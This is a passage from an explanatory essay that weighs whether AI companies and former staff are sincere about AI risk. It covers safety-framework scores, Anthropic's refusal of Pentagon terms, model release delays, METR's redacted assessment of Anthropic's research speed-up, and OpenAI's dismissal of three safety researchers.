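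*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed whether companies had promised enough by comparing 12 companies' frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

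| Part of the framework | Best practice found anywhere | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and measuring risks | 39% | 17% |

The biggest gap is in governance. A company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without knowing how to control a superintelligence, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like a pause, and several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which could let all their standards fall together.

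These scores measure written commitments, not whether a company keeps them. Anthropic's score is also based on a policy it rewrote two months later. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades conduct more broadly. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, but both got a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. These two companies talk about extinction more than their competitors do, and they scored higher on safety in general but still did badly on the danger they warn about most.

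### Refusing the Pentagon

Three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it lost the US military as a customer because it refused to lift two restrictions on the use of Claude. Its contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree, but Amodei refused.

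The department then cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The label, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, also threatened Anthropic's sales to other military contractors.

Anthropic recovered some of what it lost. Atlas Daily reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and $200 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic took in during a single later quarter. But Amodei couldn't have known in February that customers would reward him, and he was defying a government that could hurt his company in many other ways. A purely strategic company would probably have signed. The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will give something up for a principle, although the principle concerned surveillance and weapons and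 had little to do with extinction.

Hours after the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the military's classified networks. It told Axios that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI changed some of the terms but kept the contract.

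xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google had removed the obstacle a year earlier, when it deleted a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. The four companies had all expressed some concern about military uses of AI, and only one paid for it.

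### Delays, and who pays for them

Amodei says Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The best-known example is the first version of Claude, which Anthropic had working by the summer of 2022 but held back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous, and Claude came out in March 2023. In hindsight, the decision may have been very expensive. But hardly anyone, including OpenAI, knew at the time how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may not have thought it was giving up much.

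In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a "script flip", because Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 1, OpenAI was promising to release Astra broadly soon, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. A delay of a few weeks is some evidence that OpenAI acts on its warnings, but it can't have cost much, and the company gained a reputation for caution while its main rival was courting customers.

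In his November 30 essay, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic. The company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, a gain of about $105 billion at the offering valuation of $1.5 trillion.

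The delay was not a costly signal if investors were rewarding it, but it isn't clear that they were. Rumors had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and these could have excited investors more than any safety measure. Amodei also had to decide before he knew how the market would react. He said the company could extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. An extension would be better evidence of sincerity, particularly if a competitor had released a stronger model by then.

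In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that. This fits a company that believes in the measure but won't wait the full period unless others do too.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that has not campaigned to warn of AI's dangers, also accepted lower performance for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *The Next Web* reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the number of tasks it failed. Moonshot later published the weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data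 is one of the few safeguards that remain after a download, though a determined user could still train the model on such material.

The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same test, so the model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking. Moonshot gave up only a small part of the improvement, and may have wanted to reassure foreign customers and officials. But that decision did more for safety than many companies' speeches have done, and it shows that a developer can take precautions without predicting catastrophe.

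### Letting critics in

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and benchmark scores. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

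Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on evidence withheld from them.

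The redactions are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company that feared a race and didn't want to help its competitors go faster would remove the same passages as one that only wanted to protect its trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the rest. If Anthropic objected to officials reading the full version in confidence, its stated reason would look much weaker, since officials don't build rival models.

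In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In a private version of the report that METR read, the company admitted that the speed-up might be more than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. "Less than twofold" was literally true of that figure, but "about twofold" would have been more informative.

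Anthropic had a reason to round its estimate of acceleration down, because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, whereas a company trying to sound powerful would have rounded up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models. The episode is evidence that Anthropic was not exaggerating its models' power, but also that it was not completely candid.

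METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, writing that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic then gave METR much more access than before, whereas a company that only wanted a friendly evaluator would have looked for another one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

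OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said there was a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

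In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the researchers describe three different conversations. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and said OpenAI's handling of the firings was making other employees afraid to speak.

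Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private or confidential information, and working on safety doesn't excuse anyone from rules about information. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with outside evaluators would probably use these same rules, because nearly everything an evaluator needs to know is sensitive. The firings count moderately against OpenAI, mainly because it removed the person responsible for talking to the evaluator soon after an embarrassing report. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if it then restricted METR's access, a fear raised in the letter, and weaker if it gave METR a new contact and the same freedom.

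Anthropic has not been in quite the same situation. Evan Hubinger kept his job after giving his estimate of extinction risk, but he also defended the company's efforts. Coxon, who accused Anthropic of irresponsibility, had already resigned. To compare the two companies fairly, one would want to know how Anthropic treats an employee who tells an outside evaluator that managers rushed a safety test.

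### People who gave something up

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had behaved very responsibly. He was 75 and had become rich when Google bought his start-up a decade earlier, so he gave up little by resigning. But leaving removed the obvious commercial motive for his warnings, and he has kept warning about extinction for more than three years since, with no AI company to promote.

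Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, took a much bigger risk. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After *Vox* exposed the agreements that May, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. OpenAI dropped it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. But he had expected to lose them when he refused, which makes his refusal one of the strongest signals of sincerity anyone in this dispute has given.

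The agreements are also evidence that OpenAI did not see frightened former employees as good publicity, since it threatened their savings to keep them quiet. A critic could answer that OpenAI would welcome claims that its models were terrifyingly powerful and wanted to prevent only complaints about its conduct. But Kokotajlo made both kinds of statement, as most people who leave over safety do, so the company could hardly have got the first without the second.

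Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, about ten weeks before the largest share offering in history. Depending on the terms of his shares, leaving then may have cost him a lot of money. He was 27 and fairly junior, and Ball finds it odd that his posts could start a worldwide debate when better-known people had been saying the same for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI that improves itself.

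His complaint is milder than the headlines suggest. He fears that competition will eventually force even a careful company to accept greater risks, but eWeek reports that he doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners on safety now. This makes him more credible, because someone who wanted attention or revenge would have accused his former employer of something worse.

Skeptics can accept all of this and reply that true believers make excellent salespeople. Ball cites Emily Bender's complaint that news coverage treats the people who build AI as the experts on what it will do. On this view, Coxon still promoted Anthropic when he told millions of people that its researchers were close to something powerful enough to end the world, and his sincerity made the message more convincing than an advertisement.

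The reply may be right about the effect, but it changes the accusation. Kokotajlo and Coxon did not warn in order to enrich the companies they had left, and both told the public not to trust those companies. If their warnings help to sell AI, almost any warning would, including one from Bender's own side that the technology is powerful enough to harm workers. If every warning counts as a sales pitch, the theory can't help anyone decide which warnings to believe. The skeptics' better point is that willingness to lose money proves only that a person believes something, and people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.
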